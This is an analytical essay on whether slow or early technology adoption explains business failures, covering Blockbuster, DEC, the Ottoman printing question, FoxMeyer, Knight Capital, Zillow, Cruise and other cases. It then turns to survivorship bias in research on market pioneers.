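All of the main witnesses have reputations to protect. Gruenwedel (2011), in *Icahn, Antioco Opine on Blockbuster Fall*, called the essays that Antioco and Icahn published "self-serving". Royle (2024), in *Blockbuster’s ex-CEO, still plagued as ‘the guy that failed to keep up*, reports that Keyes insists Netflix did not kill the company. Antioco is more believable because he backed his opinion with his own money, buying Netflix shares at $20 after leaving Blockbuster. But his estimate of 10 million subscribers is still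 a guess about a service that was losing money when he left.

Blockbuster started renting online about six years late. It then competed hard for about three years before pulling back. Hoffman uses the case to warn against missing signals, but by 2007 Blockbuster's managers had seen the signal and acted on it. The owners and managers disagreed about whether to keep paying for the response.

### Digital Equipment Corporation

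DEC worked on RISC, a simpler processor design, for much of the 1980s, although Firstpost attributed the company's failure to not embracing it. DEC cancelled its main RISC project, Prism, in 1988, and the project's leader, Dave Cutler, went to Microsoft, where he led the development of Windows NT. The engineers whom Nadella remembered as coming from DEC had therefore worked on RISC there.

After the cancellation, DEC bought RISC processors from MIPS and put them in workstations that it began selling in 1989, two years after its rival Sun launched RISC machines. In 1992 DEC introduced Alpha, a RISC processor of its own design and one of the fastest in the world. But it had already reported its first annual loss, for the financial year ending in mid-1991, and it lost $2.8 billion the year after. The computer maker Compaq bought DEC in 1998 for $9.6 billion.

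This timing fits a modest version of the slow-adopter story. DEC protected its VAX computers, hesitated over RISC at an important moment, and probably lost workstation customers as a result. It is harder to believe that RISC would have saved the company, because DEC did adopt it and Alpha did not save it. DEC made its money from mid-sized computers that ran its own software, and customers were replacing them with cheaper machines made from standard parts. Three other makers of mid-sized computers in Massachusetts, Wang, Prime and Data General, had also gone bankrupt, left the hardware business or sold themselves by 1999. When nearly all firms of one kind fail, small differences in when they adopted a technology are unlikely to be the main reason.

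### The Ottoman ban on printing

In *Did Ottoman Sultans Ban Print?*, Kathryn Schwartz (2017) found only two actual Ottoman decrees on printing, and neither was a ban, according to a tribute by her teacher, the historian Ann Blair (2023). In 1588, Sultan Murad III ordered officials to let two European merchants sell printed books in Arabic without harassment. In 1727, Ahmed III permitted İbrahim Müteferrika, a convert to Islam, to print books in Istanbul. Earlier writers had mentioned four bans, and the usual story is that Bayezid II banned printing in the 1480s on pain of death, his son Selim I renewed the ban in 1515, and the empire fell behind Europe as a result. The earliest source Schwartz found for a ban was a French book of 1584 by André Thevet, who knew no Arabic and gave no evidence.

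The supposed dates of the bans are also odd. Leber points out in *Dealing with Printing in Sixteenth-Century Constantinople* that Bayezid received a printed geography book from Florence as a gift in 1483, the year Thevet gave for the first ban. Ten years later, Jewish refugees set up a press in Istanbul without needing special permission. Leber concludes that the authorities apparently never prohibited printing, and that Muslim readers wanted so few printed books that imports could meet the demand.

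Some economic historians accept that the original ban is doubtful but still think there were severe restrictions on printing in Arabic script, the script of Ottoman Turkish. Coşgel, Miceli and Rubin (2010), in *The Political Economy of Mass Printing*, cite the 1727 decree, which promised that printing would be "unveiled like a bride" and not hidden again, wording that sounds like the end of a prohibition. They also report an argument that the Ottoman archives hold no edicts from before 1553. If so, nobody could have seen the original ban there, but its absence is also poor evidence that it never existed.

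*The Müteferrika Press* (Sabev, 2025) collects reports that support a narrower restriction, on Arabic type rather than on the printing press itself. Two European travellers wrote that Istanbul's Jewish printers were not allowed to print in Arabic type. In 1634 a Jewish book collector planned to print an Arabic text there in Hebrew letters, because "the Turks do not want" Arabic type. These reports are independent of Thevet's claim about the two sultans.

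Coşgel and colleagues explain why a ruler might choose such a limit. In their model, θ measures how productive the permitted uses of a technology are. It equals 1 if the ruler suppresses the technology and θ\* if people may use it freely. Total output rises in proportion to θ, but the share the ruler can collect in tax changes with e^(γθ), where γ is negative if the technology weakens the people who persuade taxpayers to obey. The ruler's revenue is then proportional to

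θ × e^(γθ)

When γ is negative, revenue is highest at θ = −1/γ. Suppose free use would triple output, so that θ\* = 3. If γ is −0.2, revenue rises all the way to 3, and the ruler allows every use. If γ is −0.5, revenue peaks at 2, and the ruler allows some uses and forbids others. If γ is −1.2, revenue falls from the start, and the ruler does best by suppressing the technology, even though the country loses two thirds of what it could have produced.

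Ottoman religious scholars taught mostly by word of mouth and told people that the sultan had a right to rule. Cheap books would have weakened their hold on learning. Guns made the sultan's army stronger, so γ was positive for guns, and the Ottomans adopted them quickly. That quick adoption is a serious objection to the idea that a general fear of new things delayed printing. Still, the model shows only why a sultan might have restricted printing, not that one did.

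The evidence on demand is hard to interpret too. In 1593, a press in Rome printed Avicenna's medical textbook in Arabic. A French scholar later described an Istanbul bookseller who could not sell a copy for a long time, although he charged much less for it than for manuscripts. Sabev reports that 810 copies were still in storage in Florence in the eighteenth century, along with 1,967 copies of an edition of Euclid. But books from Europe often contained errors, and Muslim readers distrusted them, so local printers might have done better.

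Müteferrika's press might have shown whether readers wanted printed books, but its licence excluded religious ones. According to Ayalon's *The Arabic Print Revolution*, printing in the region began in earnest only in the following century. The delay could mean that readers did not want printed books, or that the printer was not allowed to sell the ones they wanted most. Leber notes that the other religious communities in the city mainly bought religious books.

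*Did the Ottomans Print Arabic-Script Texts Before the 18th Century?* (2025) describes block-printed tax receipts in Arabic script from the 1690s, before Müteferrika's press opened. The receipts may have been official documents or forgeries. If the government ordered them, it was willing to use printing for its own purposes decades before it licensed a Muslim press.

Al Olama's claim that the Ottomans "overregulated" printing may therefore be partly true, but the evidence for the ban he attributed to Selim I is very weak. His claim that advisers wanted to wait because they did not understand the machine is also doubtful. In the model of Coşgel and colleagues, the sultans understood the likely effects of printing well enough to fear them. The empire also lasted until 1922, about four centuries after Selim's supposed decree, which is a problem for anyone who treats it as a laggard that died.

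### Applying the label after the fall

Kodak, Blockbuster and DEC became standard examples of slow firms after they failed. While Kodak was still prosperous, some analysts criticised it for moving too fast. Vinokurova and Kapoor quote Ty Govatos, a securities analyst, who complained about Kodak's "10-year panic in electronic photography" and estimated that it was losing $200 million to $400 million a year. If digital cameras had taken another twenty years to catch on, business writers might now cite Kodak as a company that wasted its film profits on electronic photography.

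Shih recalls that Kodak's managers avoided discussing the decline of film in public because they feared that shops would stop giving it shelf space. Critics took their silence for ignorance. A researcher who relied on press reports and speeches from those years would probably classify Kodak as slower than it was.

A researcher can keep the outcome from influencing the label by choosing a technology and a measure of speed before looking at what happened to the firms, and then applying the measure to every firm in the industry, including those that survived. The table does a small part of this by comparing when each firm and one prominent rival first sold a product.

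| Firm and product | Rival's first sale | Firm's first sale | Delay | Bankruptcy or takeover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Kodak**, electronic cameras | Canon, 1986 | 1987 | 1 year | 2012 |
| **Blockbuster**, online DVD rental | Netflix, 1998 | 2004 | 6 years | 2010 |
| **DEC**, RISC workstations | Sun, 1987 | 1989 | 2 years | 1998 |

Judged by date of first sale, only Blockbuster was very late. This measure is crude, because a first sale shows little about how hard a company tried afterwards, and Kodak's first digital camera was for industry rather than for families. The result also depends on which product is chosen, as it did for BlackBerry. If the product were the camera phone, Kodak would count as never having adopted it, but so would most camera makers.

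The popular stories are inaccurate, but relabeling all these firms as early adopters would be just as wrong. Judging by its products and market share, Kodak belongs among the early adopters of digital photography that failed. DEC could be classed as early or late, depending on whether a two-year delay counts as late. Blockbuster still belongs among the late adopters.

Some of the criticism is still justified. Kodak kept trying to sell film and prints alongside digital pictures, and misjudged how long people would want prints. DEC protected its existing computers when it could have sold its own RISC machines sooner. Vinokurova and Kapoor accept that resistance to change probably affected some of Kodak's decisions, as it does in most large companies, but they do not think it explains the failure.

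Blockbuster is the best example for the argument for speed. If it had started renting online in 2000, it would have had four years to gain subscribers before it took on the debt from its separation from Viacom, and its shops would have given it an advantage that Netflix lacked. It is less certain that its owners would have paid for several years of losses, since they refused to in 2007, when the threat was much easier to see.

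## Firms that adopted early and failed

Other early adopters besides BlackBerry and Kodak also did badly. Since the 1980s, organisations have lost large sums on factory robots, business software, automated trading, house-price algorithms, robotaxis and AI assistants. Speakers who urge companies to adopt technology quickly seldom mention these losses.

In these cases a project, a business line or a whole firm may have failed. A project fails when the firm abandons a system or reverses a decision about it. A business line fails when the firm stops offering a product or service. A firm fails when it goes bankrupt, or sells itself because it can't carry on alone. The laggard argument is about whole firms failing, but a firm can survive many failed projects.

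### FoxMeyer

FoxMeyer Drug was a wholesaler near Dallas that delivered medicines to pharmacies and hospitals and had sales of about $5 billion a year. In 1993 it began a $65 million project to replace its old mainframe systems with R/3, a new product from the German company SAP that handles orders, stock and accounts in one system. It was also automating a new warehouse, and expected to save $40 million to $50 million a year. "We are betting our company on this," its chief information officer said in 1994. Markus and Benjamin (1997) recalled the remark in *Are you gambling on a magic bullet?*, after the bet had failed.

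R/3 was not ready for a business like FoxMeyer's. The company's mainframes processed 420,000 transactions a day, but R/3 processed only 10,000 once it was running. FoxMeyer had concluded from earlier simulations that the software could handle the load, but the simulations used too little data.

FoxMeyer then brought the launch forward by 90 days to meet a large contract it had signed to supply a consortium of university hospitals. The project team gave up redesigning the company's procedures and tested only the parts of R/3 that it had already set up, although errors in one part could spread to the rest. Workers at the old warehouses knew they would lose their jobs and left in large numbers. One manager recalled that the company encouraged its systems staff to play down problems.

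The cost rose above $100 million. In July 1996 FoxMeyer took a $34 million charge for mix-ups in stock and orders, and in August it filed for bankruptcy. McKesson, a rival, bought nearly all its assets that autumn.

Early adoption was not the only cause of FoxMeyer's failure. Phar-Mor, a discount chain that accounted for 16% of FoxMeyer's business, went bankrupt in August 1992, before the software project began, owing FoxMeyer about $74 million. The trade newsletter Pink Sheet reported that FoxMeyer's president said at the time he was "highly confident" this would not leave the company short of cash. FoxMeyer needed the hospital contract partly to replace the lost sales. Its managers also priced contracts too low because they were counting on savings that the computers had not yet produced.

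The parties who sued over the collapse disagreed about its cause. FoxMeyer's parent company accused McKesson of misusing confidential information and conspiring with drug makers to restrict FoxMeyer's credit, and sought more than $400 million. Felsenthal (1997), the bankruptcy judge, summarised these claims in *FoxMeyer Health Corp. v. McKesson Corp* while deciding which court should hear the case, and did not rule on whether they were true. The trustee who represented FoxMeyer's creditors blamed the technology project instead, and in 1998 sued SAP and Andersen Consulting for $500 million each. Both plaintiffs stood to gain from their explanations. Markus and Benjamin, who had no claim to damages, blamed unrealistic expectations of what computers could do. Scott (1999), in *The FoxMeyer Drugs' Bankruptcy*, studied the case partly as one of escalation, in which managers keep funding a project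 that is going wrong.

In 1995, Dow Corning, a maker of silicone products, began installing the same software as FoxMeyer. It trained its team poorly and planned little better than FoxMeyer had. But when it fell behind, it cut features from the first version and kept the testing. It finished in December 1998, on time and within budget. Dow Corning was bankrupt for most of that time because thousands of women had sued it over breast implants. A researcher who recorded only adoption dates and bankruptcies would count both companies as early adopters that failed, even though the software worked at Dow Corning.

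### Knight Capital

Knight Capital's loss came from missing checks rather than immature technology. Knight, a broker, handled about a tenth of trading in shares listed in the United States. On 1 August 2012 the New York Stock Exchange was due to start a trial programme for small investors' orders, and Knight changed its software so its customers could take part from the first morning. The market's regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission, described what followed in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order that Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings.

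The new code went into an order router, a system that splits customers' orders into smaller ones and sends them to exchanges. Knight meant the code to replace Power Peg, a function it had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. The programmers reused a setting that had once switched Power Peg on. Power Peg sent out small orders until a counter showed that the customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight had moved the counter to another part of the program without retesting Power Peg. If anything switched Power Peg on again, it would keep sending orders after the customer's order was complete.

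In late July, technicians copied the new code onto the router's servers, but one technician missed one of the eight. Knight had no written procedure requiring a second person to check, and nobody did. When the market opened, the seven updated servers worked properly, but on the eighth the reused setting switched on Power Peg, which turned 212 customer orders into millions of smaller ones. In about 45 minutes Knight made 4 million trades, leaving it with $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and $3.15 billion of sales it had to cover.

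Knight could have caught the fault earlier. Starting at 8:01 that morning, an hour and a half before trading opened, an internal system sent staff 97 e-mails about an error labelled "Power Peg disabled", but staff did not usually read such messages. The account in which the unwanted shares piled up had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected it to anything that could stop the orders. Engineers then made things worse by removing the new code from the seven servers that had been working correctly, which made those servers run Power Peg too.

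Knight lost more than $460 million, about $10 million for each minute of faulty trading. Outside investors rescued it within a week, and it merged with another trading firm, GETCO, the following July. It had an earlier warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks used test data by mistake and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but did not look for similar weaknesses elsewhere.

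The SEC concluded that a simple double-check could have prevented the disaster. Knight's router team had no such check in its procedures, and the SEC did not find that technicians had skipped one to meet a deadline, so more time might not have helped. The SEC had approved the exchange's programme only on 3 July, leaving brokers four weeks to finish preparing, which may have contributed. But the programme was a year-long trial, so Knight would probably have lost little by joining a week late.

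### Zillow and Cruise

Zillow, an American property website, began buying homes in 2018. It used algorithms to estimate what a home would sell for, made the owner an offer, and planned to resell within months. In the third quarter of 2021 it bought more than 9,000 homes and sold 3,036. It then found that it had paid more for many of them than it could expect to resell them for. Zillow Group (2021) announced in November that it would close the business and cut about a quarter of its staff. It wrote down the value of its homes by $304 million and expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million the next quarter.

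Zillow's chief executive, Rich Barton, said that house prices had proved far less predictable than the company had expected. The pandemic was partly responsible. Builder's *Zillow to Exit iBuyer Space, Shutter Zillow Offers Program* quotes the housing economist Ali Wolf as saying that "COVID broke our models". The business plan was also flawed. ZDNet's *Zillow says difficulty of forecasting, huge capital need felled home buying business* quotes a statement in which Zillow said that buying homes would make steady profits only on a very large scale, which would have required too much capital for too small a return. A better algorithm would have reduced the losses but would not have solved that problem.

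Zillow as a whole survived. In the quarter when its homes business lost $422 million before tax, the part of the company that runs the website and sells advertising made $130 million.

General Motors (GM) lost far more on Cruise, a self-driving car company it acquired in 2016. According to press reports, GM invested more than $10 billion in total. Cruise began driverless rides in San Francisco in 2021 and started charging for them in 2022. On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian there and threw her into the path of a Cruise vehicle. The Cruise vehicle also hit her, then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. Three weeks later, California suspended Cruise's permit to operate without drivers.

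Cruise (2024) published a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel on how the company had dealt with regulators. More than 100 employees knew that a Cruise car had dragged a pedestrian before the company briefed officials the next day. Staff planned to play a video and wait for questions, but internet trouble probably kept some officials from seeing it properly, and staff did not mention the dragging. The lawyers blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, and called the suspension a self-inflicted wound. They found no proof of a deliberate attempt to mislead. In November 2024, however, Cruise admitted in a settlement with federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence an investigation.

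GM stopped funding the robotaxis a month later. It cited the time and money that expansion would take and growing competition, and did not mention the accident (GM, 2024). The accident and GM's stated reasons are both plausible explanations. The suspension kept Cruise off the road while its main rival, Waymo, continued to carry passengers, and the business would have needed years of further spending in any case. It is harder to say whether the cars were on the road too soon, because the lawyers did not examine whether they were safe.

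### Projects that organisations abandoned or reversed

In 2012 the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston began working with IBM on a system to advise doctors about treatment. The system was meant to apply IBM's Watson software to patients' records and match patients with clinical trials, according to ITPro's *University of Texas pulls plug on IBM Big Data project* (2017). MD Anderson spent $62.1 million on it but never used it with patients. Open Minds' *University Of Texas Ends Cancer Collaboration Project With IBM* (2017) reports that nobody had adapted the system to the hospital's new records system, so it could not use current patient data. University auditors found that the project had skirted purchasing rules, according to The Cancer Letter's *Lynda Chin’s abandoned $62 million IBM Watson collaboration didn’t follow standard procedures* (2017). The auditors reviewed how MD Anderson bought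 the system, not how well it worked, so their findings don't settle whether the technology or the management was at fault.

GM had also been early with factory robots. In 1982 it set up a robot company with Fanuc of Japan, then filled several new plants with automated equipment. At its Detroit-Hamtramck plant, which opened in 1985, the robots at first damaged cars and sprayed paint on one another. GM and Toyota were also running a less automated plant together in California. Researchers found that workers there took about 19 hours to assemble a car, compared with 31 at a traditional GM plant. GM spent tens of billions of dollars on plants and equipment in that decade, but there is no reliable figure for how much was wasted on robots. Carmakers everywhere later came to depend on robots, but GM had installed too many before they worked.

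Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced in February 2024 that an AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer service agents. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had put too much emphasis on cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna began recruiting people again but kept the assistant, so it only partly reversed its adoption of generative AI.

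Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced in July 2025 that it would cut 45 customer service jobs because a new voice bot was reducing calls. The staff union said calls were increasing and that the bank was offering overtime to deal with them. In August the bank apologised and withdrew the cuts, conceding that it still needed the jobs. Ford made a similar reversal when it rehired veteran engineers, as McManus described in 2026, but Ford went on to improve its quality ranking.

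### How often haste was to blame

The table lists the eight cases other than Ford. Haste here means going ahead before finding out whether the system worked.

| Case | Loss | What failed | Main causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GM**, factory robots, 1980s | No reliable figure | Projects | Haste, immature robots |
| **FoxMeyer**, business software, 1993–96 | Over $100 million on the project | Firm | Haste, immature software, low prices, a lost customer |
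| **Knight**, order router, 2012 | Over $460 million | Firm, through a rescue and merger | Missing checks |
| **MD Anderson**, Watson, 2012–16 | $62.1 million | Project | Not established |
| **Zillow**, home buying, 2018–21 | About $550 million in write-downs and expected losses | Business line | Prices paid, need for capital, the pandemic |
| **GM**, Cruise robotaxis, 2016–24 | Over $10 billion invested | Business line | Dealings with regulators, cost, competition |
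| **Klarna**, AI assistant, 2024–25 | Not disclosed | Project, in part | Too much emphasis on cost |
| **Commonwealth Bank**, voice bot, 2025 | Not disclosed | Project | Haste |

Haste was a main cause in three of the eight cases, or four if Knight's missing check counts as haste. Price, strategy or bad luck was a main cause in three others (Zillow, Cruise and Klarna) and contributed at FoxMeyer. These are judgements, and some are debatable. For example, Zillow started buying homes four years after its rival Opendoor and was buying quickly in 2021 to catch up, so it could reasonably count as a case of haste.

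Five of the seven organisations survived, which gives some support to the argument for speed, that adopting too early costs money while adopting too late can destroy a company. But the survivors were large compared with what they lost. GM's charge for closing the robotaxi business was $0.5 billion, in a year when it earned $6.0 billion, according to GM (2025). Knight lost a similar amount and could not continue without a rescue. A company that stakes most of its money on one early project can collapse if the project fails, as FoxMeyer did.

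### Why these failures go unrecorded

Companies have little reason to publicise a failed project. They usually write off the cost among other charges, and investors soon stop asking about it. GM's half-billion-dollar charge for Cruise, its robotaxi business, was part of more than $5 billion of special charges that quarter, most of them for its business in China. According to Mathews (2024) in Fortune, GM's executives insisted for over a year that the robotaxis would return, then changed their minds. An outsider counting failures in November 2024, before that change, would have had to list Cruise as paused, not failed.

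A firm's first explanation for a failure may be wrong. When Zillow stopped making new offers in October 2021, it blamed a shortage of labour. It soon became clear that Zillow had overpaid for its homes, and within weeks it was offering about 7,000 of them to large investors for roughly $2.8 billion, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021). If prices had recovered that month, the public might have heard only about the labour shortage.

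Other failures disappear when another company buys the firm. FoxMeyer's business went to McKesson, and Knight became part of a new company, KCG Holdings. A researcher using a later list of companies will find the buyers but not the failed firms. The staff who know what went wrong have moved on, and the buyer has no reason to write a history of the failure.

Firms that sell technology add to survivorship bias by publishing their successes. MD Anderson and IBM announced their cancer system in October 2013 (*MD Anderson may sever IBM Watson partnership*, Becker's Hospital Review). The full cost became public more than three years later, and only because MD Anderson belongs to a state university, which audited the project. A private hospital could have ended the same project without disclosing the cost.

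Even a thorough investigation may be incomplete. Quinn Emanuel's lawyers collected more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 people, but none of the regulators who said that Cruise had left them uninformed. The law professor Bryant Walker Smith (2024) points out that the firm's clients included both Cruise and GM, and that its report contains nothing about GM's internal discussions.

### This list is selected too

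The eight cases were chosen because they went badly, so, like Kodak and Blockbuster, they can't be used to estimate a failure rate. Nobody has counted how many organisations made similar bets at the same time. Successes are also less likely to be documented. For example, the SEC had no reason to write an order about brokers whose software updates went smoothly.

The list also favours spectacular failures. Most of these cases became public because a regulator, a court, an auditor, a union or stock market rules forced someone to disclose them. A medium-sized private firm that wasted $2 million on a chatbot will not appear. The list therefore undercounts early adopters that failed, but public records also miss early adopters that did well without publicity.

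Some of the eight may also not have been early adopters. Zillow moved before nearly all estate agents but after Opendoor. Knight had used automated trading for years, and was early only in joining a new programme on its first day. Someone arguing for rapid adoption could remove both from the list, much as someone arguing for caution might stop counting Kodak as a laggard.

Longer lists of failures have the same defect, and may be less accurate. Catalogue of Catastrophe, an online collection of troubled projects, has no comparable list of projects that worked. Its entry *Fox-Meyer Drugs* describes the destruction of a $40 billion business, but FoxMeyer's annual sales were about $5 billion.

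### A register that would give a failure rate

To calculate how often early adopters fail, researchers would need a register that lists firms before anyone knows how they will fare. Researchers have used such a register to measure a similar bias in medicine, where many unsuccessful drug trials used to go unpublished. In 2008, Erick Turner and colleagues compared published trials of antidepressants with a complete set that companies had registered with the US drug regulator. In the journals, 94% of the trials appeared to have succeeded, compared with 51% of the complete set according to the regulator's reviews.

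A register for AI would start with every firm in an industry above a certain size on a fixed date, whether or not it had adopted AI. A national statistics office could compile it from existing business records. The register would define adoption in advance, for example as the first month in which an insurer uses AI to decide claims from real customers. Firms would report adoption when it happened, along with their planned spending and the gains they hoped for. They would also report their profits and debts so that researchers could compare firms that had been equally healthy before adopting.

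The researchers would then follow every firm for perhaps ten years and record separately whether the project was still running, the business line still open and the firm still independent. They would need to distinguish a rescue like Knight's from a sale at a high price, which is often a success. Firms that stopped answering would stay in the total, and researchers would look for them in court and company records. The people classifying firms as early or late would not know how the firms had fared.

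The register must also count failures among firms that are still waiting to adopt. Suppose 800 firms plan to wait four years, and 5% of those remaining fail each year. About 148 will fail before adopting, leaving 652. A list of adopters alone would show 652 late adopters with no failures in the first four years, making delay look much safer than it was. This is survivorship bias in favour of waiting, and critics of the laggard argument are as prone to it as supporters are to the opposite bias. To avoid it, the register should count each firm as a non-adopter until the day it adopts, and keep those that fail before then.

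Such a register would have to be large. Researchers would need about 1,100 early adopters and 1,100 late adopters to detect a difference between failure rates of 20% and 25% by the usual standards (a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of finding a real difference). If the rates were 4% and 5%, which is more realistic for big companies over a short period, they would need about 6,700 firms in each group. There are not enough companies as large as Kodak for that, so researchers studying the largest firms would have to compare profits, market share or abandoned projects instead of failure rates.

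## What research on market pioneers found

Nobody has built such a register for AI. The closest research is on market pioneers, the first firms to sell in new product categories. Since the 1980s, marketing and strategy researchers have argued over whether pioneers have a first-mover advantage, meaning that entering a market first increases their profit, market share or chance of survival. Much of the argument is about how far leaving out pioneers that failed distorts the results.

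### Studies of surviving businesses

The early evidence strongly favoured pioneers. Much of it came from PIMS (Profit Impact of Market Strategies), a database in which managers described their own business units. Among 371 consumer goods businesses, pioneers had an average market share of 29%, early followers 17% and late entrants 12%. Among 1,209 industrial businesses, pioneers also averaged 29%. *Pioneer Advantage* (Golder and Tellis, 1993) collects these results and then challenges them.

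*First-Mover Advantages from Pioneering New Markets* (Robinson, Kalyanaram and Urban, 1994) describes a similar pattern among 129 brands of packaged consumer goods. The nth brand to enter a market had about 1/√n of the pioneer's share, after allowing for advertising and positioning. In a market with four brands, this gives the pioneer about 36% and the fourth brand about 18%. In 1983 the trade magazine *Advertising Age* reported that 19 of 25 brands that had led their categories in 1923 still led them, including Kodak in cameras.

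PIMS and the packaged goods data covered only surviving businesses and brands. If pioneering is risky, then under Denrell's model it will look better among survivors than it really is.

The databases also relied on companies to say who had pioneered. For PIMS, one person in each business answered whether it was "one of the pioneers", and 52% said yes, including people at direct competitors in the same category. A manager at a market leader might sincerely believe that the company had invented the market fifty years earlier. The Advertising Age list started with the winners of 1923, many of which had entered their markets long after other firms, so it did not identify pioneers.

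### Why entering first could help or hurt

Marvin Lieberman and David Montgomery popularized the term "first-mover advantage" with a sceptical review in 1988. In a later chapter, *First-mover/pioneer strategies*, they argue that an advantage needs a specific mechanism, and they name four. A pioneer may protect its technology with patents or secrecy. It may take scarce resources, such as the best sites or the most prominent place in customers' minds. Its customers may find it expensive to switch to another supplier. Finally, its product may have network effects, becoming more useful as more people use it, so the largest supplier keeps attracting customers.

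Followers have advantages too. They save money by copying. Edwin Mansfield found in 1981 that imitators could duplicate a patented innovation for about 65% of what it had cost the pioneer, and that 60% of the innovations he studied were copied within four years. The pioneer also pays to teach customers what the product is for. The technology or the market may also shift. Docutel made the original automatic teller machines but lost its market position when banks wanted computer systems for electronic transfers. A pioneer with factories and products to protect may be slow to respond to such a shift.

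"A lot of times pioneers are not very well funded," the marketing professor Gregory Carpenter says in Kellogg Insight's *The Second Mover Advantage*. Richer competitors can then enter quickly and win the market the pioneer created. But Carpenter does not generally recommend entering late, and he thinks late entrants without a meaningful innovation have a hard time.

### The search for dead pioneers

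To find the pioneers that the databases had missed, Golder and Tellis read what independent observers had written while each market was forming, rather than asking companies about their own past. They used 450 articles and 125 books to look for the first firm to sell in each of 50 product categories. For example, investment magazines in the 1960s praised Howard Johnson's, a pioneer of restaurant franchising, as the most fabulous success among restaurant chains, a description that a modern reader would take to mean McDonald's.

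Fourteen of the categories, including bacon, tea and soap, were too old for anyone to identify the pioneer. In the other 36, pioneers did far worse than the earlier studies had suggested.

| | Pioneers | Early leaders |
|---|---|---|
| **Failed** | 47% | 8% |
| **Mean market share** | 10% | 28% |
| **Still led the market** | 11% | 53% |

An early leader is the firm with the largest market share when sales in a new category start to grow quickly. Early leaders entered an average of 13 years after the pioneer, and an average of five years after it in categories that began after the Second World War. Pioneers in those later categories typically led for only five years, often while sales were still small.

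Golder and Tellis counted a pioneer as a failure when it stopped selling in the category under its original brand name. This is closer to the end of a business line than to the death of a company, and it could happen many decades after the brand was launched. The failure rate was 28% for goods that people use up, such as soap, and 67% for durable goods, such as dishwashers. Golder and Tellis attribute the difference to faster technological change in durable goods.

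Seventeen of the 36 pioneers failed. Even if the categories had been a random sample, the true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from about a third to over 60%. The selection was not random, and it mostly favoured pioneers. Golder and Tellis took 12 categories from the Advertising Age list of long-lasting leaders and chose seven more because they had famous pioneers. All 36 categories were also established markets, so the study left out firms that pioneered a product nobody wanted.

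Abel's (1995) doctoral dissertation, *First Mover or Follower Advantage in a Dynamic Market*, found similar results across 52 consumer and industrial categories. First entrants had an average market share of 4.3%, and only 7.7% of them remained market leaders. Categories were most likely to be pioneered by small newcomers and dominated by large established firms.

### How much of the gap dead pioneers explain

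Surviving businesses that called themselves pioneers had about 30% of their markets, while the pioneers that Golder and Tellis identified had 10%. Part of the difference comes from pioneers that failed, because their market share is zero. The 53% of pioneers that survived averaged 19%, so the average for all pioneers was about 10% (0.53 × 19%).

| Group | Mean share |
|---|---|
| Surviving businesses that called themselves pioneers | About 30% |
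| Surviving pioneers that Golder and Tellis identified | 19% |
| All pioneers that Golder and Tellis identified | 10% |

On this calculation, leaving out defunct pioneers explains 9 of the 20 percentage points. Golder and Tellis attribute most of the other 11 to how earlier researchers identified pioneers.

The split is uncertain because it assumes that the self-described pioneers in the databases would have failed as often as the real ones. Golder and Tellis suspect that many were actually early leaders. Early leaders had an average market share of 28%, and only 8% of them failed. If that average counts the failures as zero, as the pioneers' average does, the surviving early leaders averaged about 30% (28 ÷ 0.92), almost exactly the figure in the databases. In that case, leaving out dead firms added only about 2 points, and calling the wrong firms pioneers added the other 18. Researchers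 outside the companies could not settle the question because the databases were confidential.

The two errors are related because when a pioneer fails, nobody is left to dispute a successful follower's claim to have been first. Abel found that in more than 80% of categories, at least one successful follower had gained a reputation as the pioneer. Some of these followers had entered more than twenty years after the actual pioneer. A survey of surviving firms therefore omits the failed pioneer and may also record a later entrant as the first.

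Advocates of waiting can also misuse these results, by comparing the 47% of pioneers that failed with the 8% of early leaders that did and concluding that a firm should enter 13 years late. This is selection on the outcome, because early leaders are followers that had already succeeded. The comparison omits all the followers that never became market leaders.

Pioneers did much worse than they appeared to in the databases, but by a rough calculation they did no worse than an ordinary follower. Golder and Tellis studied about 500 brands in 50 categories, or about ten per category. If the 36 main categories were typical, they contained 36 pioneers and about 324 followers. Pioneers still led four of these categories, so a pioneer's chance of leading was 11%. Followers led the other 32, so a follower's chance was about 10%.

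### The dispute over who came first

Robinson, Kalyanaram and Urban objected that Golder and Tellis had counted firms that barely entered the market. Their best example is light beer. Golder and Tellis named Trommer's Red Letter, which went on sale in 1961, as the pioneer, and Miller Lite, launched 14 years later, as a follower. But Trommer's Red Letter came from a small Brooklyn brewer and was on sale for only about six weeks. Robinson and colleagues think a firm should count as an entrant only if it reaches a competitive scale, which in a national market might mean national distribution.

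They also drew some markets more narrowly. Before Xerox introduced its plain-paper copier, copies on coated paper cost 19 to 25 cents each and were a nuisance to use. Xerox's copies cost about five cents, and customers did not treat the two as substitutes. On this view, which Lieberman and Montgomery share, Xerox pioneered plain-paper copying instead of following 3M into copying. With eight changes of this kind, the number of pioneers that still led their markets rises from four to 12 of the 36.

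Golder and Tellis had anticipated the objection, arguing that if researchers may divide markets finely enough, the leader of every subcategory can count as its pioneer and no evidence could count against pioneering. They quoted a 1959 Business Week article reporting that Xerox was entering a field with about 30 competitors. Requiring a pioneer to have reached a competitive scale creates a similar difficulty, since firms that fail quickly seldom do. The rule sensibly excludes Trommer's, but it would also exclude a serious pioneer that ran out of money before it could expand.

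Even if all eight firms that no longer count as pioneers under the changed definitions were among the 17 failures, nine of the 36 pioneers, or a quarter, would still have failed. Urban and colleagues wrote in 1986 that they knew of no failed pioneers in the categories they studied.

### A comparison with ordinary followers

In 2002 William Robinson and Sungwook Min published the comparison that Golder and Tellis lacked, between 167 market pioneers and the 267 firms that entered next. They used the Thomas Register, an annual guide that lists American manufacturers free of charge, to find 167 markets for industrial goods that began in the 1960s, 1970s and 1980s. They followed both groups of firms, whether or not the firms succeeded.

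| | Pioneers | Early followers |
|---|---|---|
| **Survived five years** | 87% | 70% |
| **Survived ten years** | 66% | 48% |

A third of the pioneers failed within ten years, which is consistent with the earlier work because Golder and Tellis counted failures over a brand's whole life. The new finding is that early followers failed more often than pioneers. Rajshree Agarwal, who also used the Thomas Register, found that firms entering at the earliest stage of a market had the highest survival rates, although she did not separate pioneers from the followers that entered soon after them.

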